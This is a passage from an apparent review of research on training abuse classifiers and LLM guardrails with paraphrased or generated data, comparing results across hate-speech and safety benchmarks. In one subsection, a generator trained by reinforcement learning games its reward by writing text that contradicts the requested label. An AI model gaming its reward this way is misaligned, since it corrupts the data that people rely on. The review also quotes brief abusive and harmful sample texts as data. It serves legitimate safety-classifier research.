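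A builder could run the missing experiment with an open model that has both an ordinary and an uncensored version. The builder would give both versions the same policies, prompts and sampling settings, and screen their output with the same label check. They would then train a guardrail on each version's output, repeat the training several times, and compare the guardrails' recall on organic text at the same false positive rate.

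The ordinary version would refuse some requests, so the builder would need to run the comparison twice. In the first run, each guardrail would train on everything its generator produced, which would measure the full practical effect of the refusals. In the second, the builder would cut both datasets to the same number of examples for each harm, so any remaining difference would come from how the two versions write. Adding the model's base version, which has had neither instruction tuning nor safety tuning, would help show whether the polite style comes from safety tuning or from instruction tuning in general.

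## Do classifiers trained on rewritten abuse recognise abuse written by people?

To detect abuse on social media, researchers trained one classifier on posts that people wrote and another on a language model's paraphrases of those posts, then tested both on other human-written posts. The classifier trained on paraphrases did about as well as the one trained on the originals, and sometimes much better on posts from a different dataset. Classifiers trained on text that a model wrote without a source post have less consistent and often worse results.

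The reason may be how much of the content comes from a person. A paraphrase keeps the topic, target and abusive meaning of a real post and changes only the wording. When a model turns a safe text into an unsafe one, as in Mistral's rewriting for Shieldstral, only the topic comes from the source and the model has to invent the abuse.

| Kind of rewriting | Source post | Rewrite | What the model supplies |
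|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the label | "new bloke at work barely speaks english, send him home" | "The new guy at my job hardly knows English, ship him back" | Wording |
| Changes the label | "new bloke at work is still learning english" | "The new man at work is inferior because he cannot speak English" | Wording and hostility |

This explanation assumes that a paraphrase really does keep the target and the abusive meaning, which is often false.

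### Replacing posts with paraphrases

In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) wanted to share abuse datasets without exposing the people who wrote the posts. They took 2,161 training posts from Multi-Domain Agreement (MDA), a dataset of English tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, labelled for offensive language. They took another 3,013 from Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a dataset of English posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, labelled for hate speech, a narrower category.

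Llama 2 7B Chat did all the rewriting. Its safety training discourages it from writing abuse, so the team asked it to reword existing posts. Three prompts asked for a plain paraphrase, and three asked for a more informal version to counter the model's tendency to use neutral language. The team ran each prompt three times, so every post had at least nine candidate rewrites of each kind.

Software then discarded rewrites nearly identical to the original. Next, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the original posts labelled each rewrite that was left, and the team dropped those whose label differed from the original's. These label changes accounted for at least 95% of all rejections. The team then picked one remaining rewrite per post at random and left out any post that had none.

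The table shows the scores of RoBERTa classifiers trained on each version, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives macro F1, which covers both classes, followed by F1 for the abusive class alone. HateCheck is a set of about 3,700 test sentences, 69% of them hateful, that people built from templates to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors.

| Training data | Examples | Tested on MDA | Tested on MHS | Tested on HateCheck |
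|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA originals | 2,161 | 0.779 / 0.720 | 0.661 / 0.595 | 0.519 / 0.573 |
| MDA paraphrases | 1,444 | 0.779 / 0.706 | 0.680 / 0.607 | 0.508 / 0.552 |
| MDA informal rewrites | 1,557 | 0.783 / 0.713 | 0.684 / 0.611 | 0.470 / 0.490 |
| MHS originals | 3,013 | 0.540 / 0.260 | 0.791 / 0.688 | 0.338 / 0.206 |
| MHS paraphrases | 2,435 | 0.629 / 0.423 | 0.787 / 0.694 | 0.351 / 0.236 |
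| MHS informal rewrites | 2,587 | 0.606 / 0.381 | 0.793 / 0.697 | 0.359 / 0.255 |

When the test posts came from the same dataset as the training posts, rewriting the training posts changed the scores by less than 1.5 points, even though the rewritten sets were smaller. The largest gain was across datasets, where a classifier trained on MHS paraphrases had an F1 of 0.423 for abusive tweets in MDA, 16 points more than one trained on the originals. But rewriting the MDA tweets lowered scores on HateCheck, by up to eight points for the abusive class. All the HateCheck scores are poor, since a classifier that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.81 for the hateful class.

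Casula and colleagues suggest that rewriting removes words that are specific to one dataset. In the original MDA tweets, the words most typical of the abusive class were "CHEATER" and four swear words. In the paraphrases, they included "person", "individual" and "expressing". A classifier trained on the paraphrases therefore can't rely on swearing as much.

The experiment supports the idea that a paraphrase is useful because it keeps what a person wrote, but the label filter complicates the comparison with the originals. The filter probably removed ambiguous examples, and the team did not train a classifier on originals filtered the same way. The filter also depends on a classifier trained on labelled human posts, so a builder without such posts could not use this method.

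The rewrites did protect the writers' privacy. An annotator using a search engine found about 60% of the original tweets that were still online, but found none of them by searching for the rewrites.

### What paraphrasing did to the posts

The same research group repeated the experiment on a larger scale later that year. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct paraphrase each of 30,132 MHS posts once. This time the team trained classifiers both with and without the label filter. The table gives macro F1 as a range over the three models.

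| Training data | Share labelled hateful | MHS | MDA | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 26% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases, no label filter | 26% | 0.754–0.772 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Paraphrases, label filter | 2–4% | 0.802–0.808 | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Originals and unfiltered paraphrases | 26% | 0.809–0.812 | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |

Compared with training on the originals, training on unfiltered paraphrases lowered scores by four to six points on MHS but raised them by about 17 points on MDA and at least 21 on HateCheck. Combining the paraphrases with the originals removed the loss on MHS and kept part of the gains on MDA and HateCheck. Filtering the paraphrases nearly eliminated the gain on MDA and left HateCheck scores slightly below those for the originals.

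Two annotators then read 3,000 of the paraphrases, half of them made from hateful posts. Almost half of the 3,000 had changed label, mostly from hateful to harmless, so at least about half of the hateful posts, and probably many more, had lost their hateful meaning. A few changes went the other way, as when a model turned a sarcastic defence of a minority into a sincere attack. Llama failed outright, by refusing or merely describing the post, in 14% of its outputs, Mistral in 11% and Mixtral in 5%.

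Paraphrasing also removed the targeted identity group from more than a third of the posts that mentioned one. References to gender, race and sexuality declined most, while those to religion and disability were preserved more often. When a post concerned several groups at once, such as Black women, more than half of the paraphrases mentioned only one group or none.

Paraphrasing with Mixtral also removed the slurs. In the original posts, slurs and swear words were among the best indicators of hate against every group. In the paraphrases, the best indicators included "individual", "woman" and "homosexual". Casula and colleagues warn that a classifier could come to treat such ordinary words as signs of hate. A guardrail with this flaw would flag harmless messages about the groups it is supposed to protect.

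These findings undermine the simple version of the explanation, that paraphrases transfer well because they keep the label of a real post. If so, removing the paraphrases that lost the label should have improved transfer, but it made transfer worse. The filter also removed most of the hateful examples, which may account for some of the difference.

The team suggests that unfiltered paraphrases helped because their wording was more varied, or because they led the classifier to rely on different shortcuts. Another possibility is that the classifier learned to flag more text, including mild sentences, because thousands of the mild sentences in its training data were still marked as hateful. Flagging mild sentences would hurt its results on MHS, where the definition of hate is narrow. It would help on MDA, where anything offensive counts, and on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful and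 many name a group in neutral words.

F1 scores alone cannot distinguish this from a real improvement in recognising abuse. The classifiers were not flagging indiscriminately, because flagging everything would give a macro F1 of only 0.41 on HateCheck. But a classifier trained on the originals might have done nearly as well with a lower threshold. Comparing the versions at the same false positive rate would show whether recognition improved.

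An uncensored model might preserve more of the abuse. Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 4chan posts, and OpenAI's classifier still labelled 92% of the rewrites harmful. In the MHS experiment, the label filter accepted only about 5% to 12% of the paraphrases of hateful posts. The posts, prompts and classifiers all differed, so safety training may explain only part of this gap. Mistral's two models have fewer safeguards than Llama 2, yet they preserved the hateful meaning only slightly more often. Asking a model to paraphrase may itself encourage formal, polite prose.

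### Edits that change the label

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people and language models could change a text's label with as few edits as possible. The human edits came from two earlier datasets. For sexism, crowdworkers had made sexist texts harmless. For hate speech, experts had made hateful texts harmless and had also turned harmless texts into hateful ones. Three models attempted the same edits: ChatGPT, Flan-T5 (an open model from Google) and Polyjuice (an older system built on GPT-2).

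They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data, mixing original texts with edits from each source. Classifiers trained with human edits did worse on the original dataset than those trained without edits, but better on nearly all the others. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results on other datasets and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

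Human edits therefore improved transfer even though they changed the label, so changing a label does not in itself make a text poor training data. The difference between people and models must come from how they make the change.

The models often failed to change the label when they edited a text. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sexist generalisation. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits per method for each task without seeing the originals. ChatGPT's edits had the wrong label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Across all three models, the figures were 57% and 70%. Some of ChatGPT's refusals also ended up in the training data labelled as hate speech.

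ChatGPT also rewrote more than people did, changing an average of 14.5 words or punctuation marks per hate-speech text, compared with 6.7. Its hateful versions could be crude. The five hate-speech examples whose edits a classifier could learn most easily were all ChatGPT's and contained the word "filthy". In most of them, ChatGPT had added an insult to a neutral sentence about someone's nationality or religion. One was about the coronavirus and attacked nobody.

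The results fit the idea that models do worst when they have to invent abuse. People's advantage over ChatGPT was greater for hate speech, where some edits added abuse, than for sexism, where every edit removed it. But the higher rate of wrong labels for hate speech could also explain the difference, and the researchers did not report that rate separately for the two kinds of edit.

They left the labels unchecked during training to see how a fully automatic process would perform. A builder who checks labels should get better results. ChatGPT was also running GPT-3.5 at the time, and newer models probably follow such instructions more reliably. In 2025, however, Pletenev and colleagues still found that toxic sentences made from neutral ones were worse training data than those written by people, even when the models no longer refused.

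### Text written without a source post

When a model writes a new post, it doesn't take the target or the abuse from a particular person's post. Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, added such text to four widely used English datasets and called its benefit "unreliable". The added text also had unpredictable effects on which words the classifiers associated with abuse. In some cases, repeating the real posts worked just as well. They generated the text with GPT-2, which was already old by then.

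Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, trained classifiers only on generated text. For each of six datasets, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized OpenAI model, on the toxic posts and another on the harmless ones. Each copy then generated about 40,000 texts. They used a classifier trained on the real posts to remove any generated text that did not clearly match its intended label.

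The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that passed this filter and the macro F1 (in per cent) of classifiers tested on real posts. For the last two columns, the team reduced the larger class so that half of the training data was toxic.

| Dataset | Toxic texts kept | Real posts | Generated | Real, balanced | Generated, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (tweets) | 13% | 65.9 | 75.9 | 85.1 | 83.1 |
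| HatEval (tweets) | 55% | 65.8 | 77.8 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| PCL (patronising language) | 23% | 64.2 | 62.7 | 81.5 | 73.4 |
| GermEval (German comments) | 13% | 52.3 | 36.2 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| Stormfront (white supremacist forum) | 57% | 70.5 | 50.7 | 84.4 | 40.3 |
| Davidson (tweets) | 4% | 92.4 | 45.7 | 92.6 | 75.7 |

Generated text could replace real posts as training data on some datasets but failed badly on others. Only four of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, but with just five test runs each, a large loss could easily be missed. For instance, the 20-point loss on Stormfront's unbalanced data was not significant. The apparent gains on Founta and HatEval are just as doubtful, because the scores for real posts varied by 15 points or more between runs.

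Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz also report errors in preparing the data, including test posts that leaked into the training data for Founta and GermEval. They blame the poor results mainly on a harm filter in GPT-3, but they did not test another generator. They had fine-tuned GPT-3 on real posts, which should have made its text more like human abuse than text from a prompt alone, but it was still an unreliable substitute.

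In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) used a method between paraphrasing and free generation. They gave GPT-4 or Llama 2 70B one real example and asked for nine similar texts with the same label. Two of their ten tasks, offensive language in Danish and condescension, involved abuse or something close to it. In both, adding more human-labelled examples generally worked better than adding generated ones. Llama 2 produced no usable Danish text. Starting from a real, correctly labelled example therefore doesn't always make generated text as useful as a human post.

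In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli started with only 1,000 labelled MHS posts and added up to 30,000 texts from Llama 3.1 and several smaller models. They either fine-tuned the generator on the posts or put three of them in its prompt. For comparison, they used a much simpler method to make 30,000 altered copies of the posts, replacing words with synonyms and inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. The table gives F1 for the hateful class, with HateCheck scores as a range over seven identity groups.

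| Added to the 1,000 posts | MHS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.652 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Exact copies | 0.653 | not reported |
| Copies with random word changes | 0.714 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Generated texts (24 versions) | 0.652–0.709 | 0.06–0.46 |

Random word changes beat every generator, narrowly on MHS and by a wide margin on HateCheck. This is good evidence for staying close to real posts, because an altered copy nearly always keeps the original's topic, target and label. But exact copies keep them too and did not help, so some variation is also necessary. Class balance may also have contributed, since half the altered copies were hateful, compared with about a quarter of MHS as a whole. It can't be the whole reason, because several generated sets were also half hateful.

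The realism of the generated text had little to do with how much it improved the classifier. Annotators read 70 texts from each model version, all of which had passed a label filter. The most realistic texts came from a fine-tuned base version of Llama 3.1. Annotators judged 89% of them realistic and 98% correctly labelled, but adding this model's text raised F1 only to 0.668. The sampled texts from one version of T5, an older Google model, were all nonsense, yet adding its text raised F1 to 0.700. A higher score after adding generated text is therefore weak evidence that the text resembles what people write.

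### Why subjective labels are harder

People disagree over what counts as abusive, which may be why generated text works less well for detecting abuse than for sorting news or catching spam. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested this idea on ten tasks, none of which involved abuse. They ranked the tasks by objectivity, using 540 comparisons in which 54 crowdworkers chose the more objective of two tasks. They then trained classifiers on either real data or text from GPT-3.5.

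Training BERT on generated text instead of real text lowered its macro F1 by an average of 5.5 points on the four least subjective tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and by 27.4 points on the six most subjective, such as detecting humour and sarcasm. When the prompt included real examples, the losses shrank to 3.9 and 10.8 points. The prompt told GPT-3.5 not to rewrite the examples, so real text helped even when it served only as something to imitate.

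The team offers two reasons for the larger losses. The generated texts were less varied than real ones, and the gap was greater for subjective tasks. Subjective labels also reflect the majority view of a particular group of annotators, which a generator has no access to. For most tasks, classifiers trained on generated text were more accurate on the examples that people agreed about.

However, the loss figures may exaggerate the problem. Crowdworkers barely agreed on which texts in the humour dataset were funny, yet a classifier trained on the real data was 97% accurate, probably because it had learned to recognise where the jokes came from. Generated text would not contain that cue, so a classifier trained on it would score lower without being any worse at recognising humour.

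For abuse, these reasons favour paraphrasing real posts over turning safe text into abuse. If a paraphrase keeps the post's meaning, the annotators' label still applies, and that label reflects their view of where banter becomes an insult. When a model turns safe text into abuse, the label depends on where the model places that boundary. Making the abuse blatant reduces the risk of a wrong label but gives the classifier few borderline cases to learn from.

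### From posts to chatbot requests

A hateful post does harm through its wording, so a model that tones it down can remove the harm. With a harmful request to a chatbot, most of the harm lies in what the answer would make possible, so "how do i get into my gfs phone without her knowing" stays harmful when reworded as "Could you explain how to access my girlfriend's phone without her knowledge?" Paraphrased requests for dangerous help should therefore keep their labels more often than paraphrased hateful posts.

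Making a safe request unsafe may also be easier than inventing hate speech. A model can make a question about resetting one's own phone harmful by changing whose phone it is, without imitating anyone's insults. The rewritten requests still have to match the purposes real users have and how openly they state them. For example, someone spying on a partner may say only that they are worried about her.

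Besides requesting instructions, users paste in abusive posts, insult the chatbot, ask for help writing a threat or describe their own despair. When they describe despair, the wording can be the main sign of danger. A model that rewrites "cant do this anymore, whats the point" as "I am finding my circumstances difficult" removes most of the warning. The studies of social media posts are a better guide to these kinds of messages than to requests for instructions.

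The closest evidence on chatbot prompts is mixed. When Dinută and colleagues trained a guardrail with paraphrases from uncensored models, its score rose on one benchmark and fell on another. Unlike the studies of posts, theirs did not replace human prompts with paraphrases. A builder could test that replacement on chat logs. Having people label the original requests and their paraphrases separately would also show how often paraphrasing changed what users were asking for.

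## Do guardrails trained on generated data transfer to benchmarks they have not seen?

Mistral trained Shieldstral with and without rewritten text. The rewrites greatly raised F1 on other machine-written text but not on AEGIS2.0, whose prompts come largely from people.

Few other experiments isolate the effect of generated data from that of the rest of a guardrail's training set. In the closest ones, guardrails trained largely on generated text caught most harmful messages in benchmarks they had not seen, but often flagged too many harmless ones at the default threshold.

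### Shieldstral with and without rewritten text

The table gives the ablation results as percentages. The first three columns of figures are for a validation set written by the same language models that wrote the training rewrites, and the last column is for validation data from AEGIS2.0.

| Version | Precision, generated set | Recall, generated set | F1, generated set | F1, AEGIS2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
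| Public data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Public data and rewrites | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Merged (the released model) | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

On the generated set, the rewrites more than doubled recall but lowered precision by 15 points. The rise in F1 overstates the improvement. Before any safety training, the base model answered "no" to every question and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer must be "yes" for about 62% of the set. A guardrail that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%, well above the 61.1% of the version trained on public data. The published figures also imply that the rewrites raised the false positive rate from about 8% to about 50%.

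Most of these false positives were still harmful messages, because a text in this set that should get a "no" is usually harmful in some other way. The version trained on rewrites answered "yes" to about half of the texts that should get a "no". This fits poorly with Mistral's argument, because the rewrites were supposed to teach the guardrail to tell similar categories apart.

Merging largely fixed the problem without new training data. Mistral combined the weights of three models, giving 60% to the version with rewrites, 30% to the version without them and 10% to an ordinary chat model of the same size. The merged model's false positive rate on the generated set was about 13%. One explanation is that the version with rewrites could already distinguish the categories fairly well but scored nearly everything too high. This is hard to check because Mistral reports results only at a threshold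 of 0.5.

On AEGIS2.0, the rewrites lowered both precision and recall by one or two points. This loss may be too small to mean much. When Mistral switched to a different fine-tuning method, F1 on the same data changed by 0.7 points, half as much as with the rewrites, and *Shieldstral* describes the two methods as not significantly different overall. AEGIS2.0 may also not be a held-out benchmark here. Mistral kept all evaluation samples out of the training data but did not say whether it also excluded all other data from the same sources.

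The released Shieldstral model scored an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test set, which Mistral built with different language models and starting texts. Shieldstral therefore probably learned more than the patterns specific to the models that wrote its training data. But the test set uses the same method of turning one text into two contrasting harmful versions, and all of its text is machine-written. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which reasons about a written policy before it answers, scored 94.1% without being trained on Mistral's rewrites. Mistral did not report a score on this set for the version of Shieldstral trained without the rewrites.

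Shieldstral's most prominent result is an average F1 of 84.9% on public text benchmarks, which equals the average of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model nearly seven times larger. This result cannot be credited to rewriting, because Mistral published the average only for the merged model, and public text samples outnumbered the rewrites by ten to one in training. On AEGIS2.0, the only public dataset for which Mistral compared the versions, the one without rewrites did best.

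### Better ranking with a lower F1

Ilin and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of generated text, which came from an uncensored model. They began with a 300-million-parameter classifier trained on a cleaned mixture of ToxicChat, WildGuard and SALAD-Bench (another collection of safety prompts). They then fine-tuned the uncensored model, a Dolphin version of Mistral 7B, on examples that were difficult for the classifier, used it to generate 10,000 new examples, and trained the classifier further on those.

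The table shows the classifier's results before and after this extra training. "Area" is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well the classifier ranks the texts, regardless of the threshold.

| Test set | In the training mixture? | F1 before | F1 after | Area before | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| HarmBench | No | 0.839 | 0.874 | not meaningful | not meaningful |
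| ToxicChat | Yes | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| WildGuard | Yes | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench were probably held out. The paper's general description lists all four datasets as used for "testing and training", but its account of this experiment names only the three in the mixture. ToxicChat was certainly not held out, because its training examples were used to train the classifier and to tune the generator.

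On ToxicChat, F1 fell by 11 points while the ranking improved by nearly five points. This can happen when a classifier's scores all rise but the threshold stays the same. In this invented example, a guardrail scores eight messages before and after further training.

| Message | Correct verdict | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| B | Harmful | 0.70 | 0.95 |
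| C | Harmful | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| D | Harmless | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E | Harmless | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| F | Harmless | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| G | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| H | Harmless | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Before the extra training, a threshold of 0.5 flags A, B and D. Two of the three flags are right and one harmful message is missed, so F1 is 67%. After the training, the ranking is perfect, with every harmful message scoring higher than every harmless one. But the same threshold now flags everything except H, and F1 falls to 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would raise F1 to 100%.

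Something similar probably happened to the Apple classifier. HarmBench contains no harmless text, so F1 on it depends only on recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, which must have risen from about 72% to 78%. If the classifier also flagged more on ToxicChat, where nearly all messages are harmless, most of the new flags would have been false alarms. Separate precision and recall figures would settle this, but Ilin and colleagues do not report them.

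On WildGuard, F1 rose by three points while the ranking stayed the same, so the extra training seems only to have moved the scores to a better place relative to the threshold. The rankings suggest that the generated data helped on ToxicChat, even though F1 fell there, and made no difference on WildGuard.

A bad threshold is much easier to fix than a bad ranking, but fixing it requires messages from the product's users. Since most products receive very few harmful messages, an operator can set a rough threshold at the score that only 1% of unlabelled messages exceed. To measure how many harmful messages this threshold misses, the operator needs real messages that people have labelled. A builder with only generated data may therefore have a guardrail that ranks users' messages well but no reliable way to decide which to block.

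The best evidence of transfer in this experiment is that the classifier's ranking score on OpenAI Moderation rose from 0.704 to 0.751, though this was still well below the 0.887 that the team quotes as the best published result. The team did not give another copy of the classifier the same amount of extra training on real examples, so part of the gain could have come from the extra training rather than the generated text.

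In the team's larger experiment, which used up to a million generated queries, adding more data improved some results and worsened others. On WildGuard, the full million raised F1 from 0.829 to 0.855 but slightly lowered the area under the curve, a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on the threshold, from 0.899 to 0.890. On ToxicChat, the area rose from 0.442 to 0.666 with the first 100,000 queries, then fell to 0.565 with a million.

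### Rewarding the generator for difficult examples

Ilin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write examples that the classifier would misclassify. The reward was the classifier's loss, which is high when its prediction disagrees with the example's label. They hoped this would produce subtle cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The generator could earn the reward more easily by writing text that didn't match the requested label. If it wrote an unsafe text when instructed to write a safe one, the classifier would correctly call the text unsafe but incur a high loss because the label was "safe". The team inspected the output and found that the generator had begun to do this in both directions. The classifier then trained on these mislabeled examples.

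After one round of this training, the classifier had an F1 of 0.566 on ToxicChat, about the same as without the reward. After two rounds, F1 was 0.470 and the area under the curve was 0.694, compared with 0.737 for the classifier that had not seen this generated text. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because the classifier had become worse at ranking examples. A separate label check, like the debates in BARRED, would probably have removed many of the bad examples, but the generator would still have been rewarded for producing them.

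### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Guardrails tend to do worse on text from an unfamiliar source, whoever wrote it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested this with 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless prompts, training simple classifiers on the internal states of four language models and leaving out one dataset at a time. On the datasets left out, a classifier was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points less likely to score a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one than in ordinary tests, where every dataset also contributed to training. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a guardrail has plenty of opportunity to rely on cues about a prompt's source.

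A lower score on a new benchmark is therefore not enough to show that generated data is to blame. To test that, researchers need to compare how much scores drop for guardrails trained on data written by a language model and for guardrails trained on data written by people.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) studies a different question, but its results allow a rough version of this comparison. Its guardrail, LR-GUARD, is Llama 3.1 8B adapted to weigh a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt without writing out its reasoning. The researchers trained separate versions on AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and tested each version on all three datasets.

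ToxicChat's messages come from real users, whereas WildGuardMix is mostly machine-written. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items, and by the paper's counts, language models wrote about 87% of them.

The table gives F1 for unsafe prompts, in per cent. LR-GUARD learned from ARBITER, a slower guardrail, and LEG is a lighter classifier that comes in two sizes. Bold figures are from tests on the dataset that supplied the training data.

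| Training data | Guardrail | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | LEG base | **86.6** | 75.6 | 67.6 |
| | LEG large | **87.5** | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| | ARBITER | **87.2** | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| | LR-GUARD | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | LEG base | 82.1 | **86.9** | 55.3 |
| | LEG large | 81.6 | **87.7** | 61.7 |
| | ARBITER | 81.9 | **89.1** | 68.0 |
| | LR-GUARD | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
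| ToxicChat | LEG base | 78.6 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| | LEG large | 78.0 | 67.5 | **78.6** |
| | ARBITER | 78.9 | 73.4 | **82.3** |
| | LR-GUARD | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

On real users' messages in ToxicChat, the LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix, which is mostly generated, scored 14 points lower than the one trained on ToxicChat itself. The one trained on AEGIS2.0, whose prompts are largely human, scored 13 points lower. The mostly generated data was only 1.1 points worse, which is about the size of the normal variation between training runs.

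The choice of data mattered more for weaker classifiers. Training LEG base on WildGuardMix instead of AEGIS2.0 lowered its ToxicChat score by 12 points. The difference was 8 points for LEG large, 4 for ARBITER and 1 for LR-GUARD. Builders who need a very small guardrail may therefore have more reason to care about the source of their training data.

Training on real users' messages did not ensure good transfer either. LR-GUARD scored 15 points lower on WildGuardMix when trained on ToxicChat than when trained on WildGuardMix itself. On AEGIS2.0, all four guardrails scored about three points higher after training on WildGuardMix than after training on ToxicChat. If AEGIS2.0 favors neither training set, then WildGuardMix, which is mostly generated, transferred better to it.

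### Missed harm and false alarms on ToxicChat

Islam and colleagues also broke down the errors for one training run of each LR-GUARD version. The results below are for ToxicChat, where about 7% of messages are harmful, judging by these figures.

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.2% | 4.4% | 59.9% |
| WildGuardMix | 90.6% | 5.3% | 56.6% |
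| ToxicChat | 85.4% | 1.4% | 82.6% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix caught more of the harmful messages than the version trained on ToxicChat, and its F1 was lower only because it wrongly flagged more harmless ones. In 1,000 messages like those tested, about 71 would be harmful. The WildGuardMix version would catch 64 of them and wrongly flag 50 harmless messages, while the ToxicChat version would catch 61 and wrongly flag 13.

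This is evidence against the simplest sceptical prediction, that a guardrail trained mainly on machine-written harm will fail to notice harm from real users. It does not show that the WildGuardMix version is better at telling harmful text from harmless text, because raising its threshold until it made as few false alarms as the ToxicChat version would also lower its recall, perhaps by a lot. Islam and colleagues do not report a ranking measure that would show how much.

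How often the same guardrail wrongly flagged harmless text or missed harmful text varied between datasets. The WildGuardMix version wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts in its own test set but 40% of those in AEGIS2.0. The ToxicChat version missed 15% of harmful messages in its own test set but 37% of those in WildGuardMix. These large shifts probably reflect differences in what each dataset's builders counted as harmful, as well as in the text.

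This is a poor test of authorship because the datasets also differ in size and in the kinds of harm they contain, and WildGuardMix has many jailbreaks. Rao and colleagues built those jailbreaks from tactics found in real chat logs, so they are not entirely a language model's invention. WildGuardMix also includes some prompts from people.

The comparison is even less informative about uncensored generators because LR-GUARD judges prompts. Rao and colleagues used three Dolphin models, alongside ordinary ones, to write responses for WildGuardMix, but what LR-GUARD learned from the dataset did not depend on how those models write harmful answers.

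### Removing real prompts from WildGuard's training data

WildGuard includes a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Rao and colleagues retrained their guardrail several times, each time leaving out one part of the training data. The table gives F1 scores (%) for prompts on five public benchmarks and on WildGuardTest, their own test set, whose prompts are machine-written. Item counts come from their description of the dataset and are approximate for the generated parts.

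| Part left out | Items | Average of public benchmarks | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Generated jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 40,400 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Generated direct requests | 31,500 | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Prompts from real chat logs | 1,888 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 9,491 | 84.8 | 86.8 |

Prompts from chat logs made up 2.2% of the training data, but removing them lowered the average score on the public benchmarks almost as much as removing 31,500 generated requests. Nearly all of the loss was on ToxicChat, where F1 fell by 10.3 points. The other four benchmarks together lost less than a point. The score on WildGuardTest's machine-written prompts changed by only 0.2 points.

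Training on a small amount of organic text thus made a large difference on organic test data and almost none on other tests. A builder who relied on WildGuardTest would have concluded that the chat logs were useless. Mistral and many others evaluate their guardrails on the same test set, so they could miss similar weaknesses.

Rao and colleagues report only F1 for this comparison, so the 10-point loss could come from more missed harmful messages or more false alarms. Half of the prompts from chat logs were harmless, and without them the guardrail may have flagged more ordinary messages, which would fit the pattern of false alarms in LR-GUARD. ToxicChat may also be an unusually favourable test for the chat-log prompts, since both come from people talking to publicly available chatbots.

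The result supports combining generated and real data, but not replacing generated data altogether. Leaving out the generated jailbreaks lowered the score on WildGuardTest's jailbreak prompts by 8.4 points. The team acknowledges that 1,888 prompts from chat logs cannot cover every situation.

### Generated additions in HarmAug

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with 435 million parameters on WildGuardMix, then trained another with 100,000 more generated harmful prompts added. Llama Guard 3, a larger guardrail from Meta, labelled the new examples. The table gives averages over three runs.

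| Test set | F1 without | F1 with | Area without | Area with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench responses | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.834 | 0.827 |

None of the training data came from OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat or HarmBench. The guardrail's ranking score improved by nine points on OpenAI Moderation and seven on ToxicChat, which is some of the clearest evidence that generated harmful prompts can help a guardrail on unfamiliar text, including text written by people. F1 rose by less than two points on each, so someone who kept the threshold at 0.5 would miss most of the benefit.

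Lee and colleagues also tried making random word changes to existing training texts, as Casula and Tonelli did. This raised the average area from 0.796 to 0.816, about half of the improvement in ranking achieved with the generated prompts, which raised it to 0.836. Average F1 fell by about a point with the random changes.

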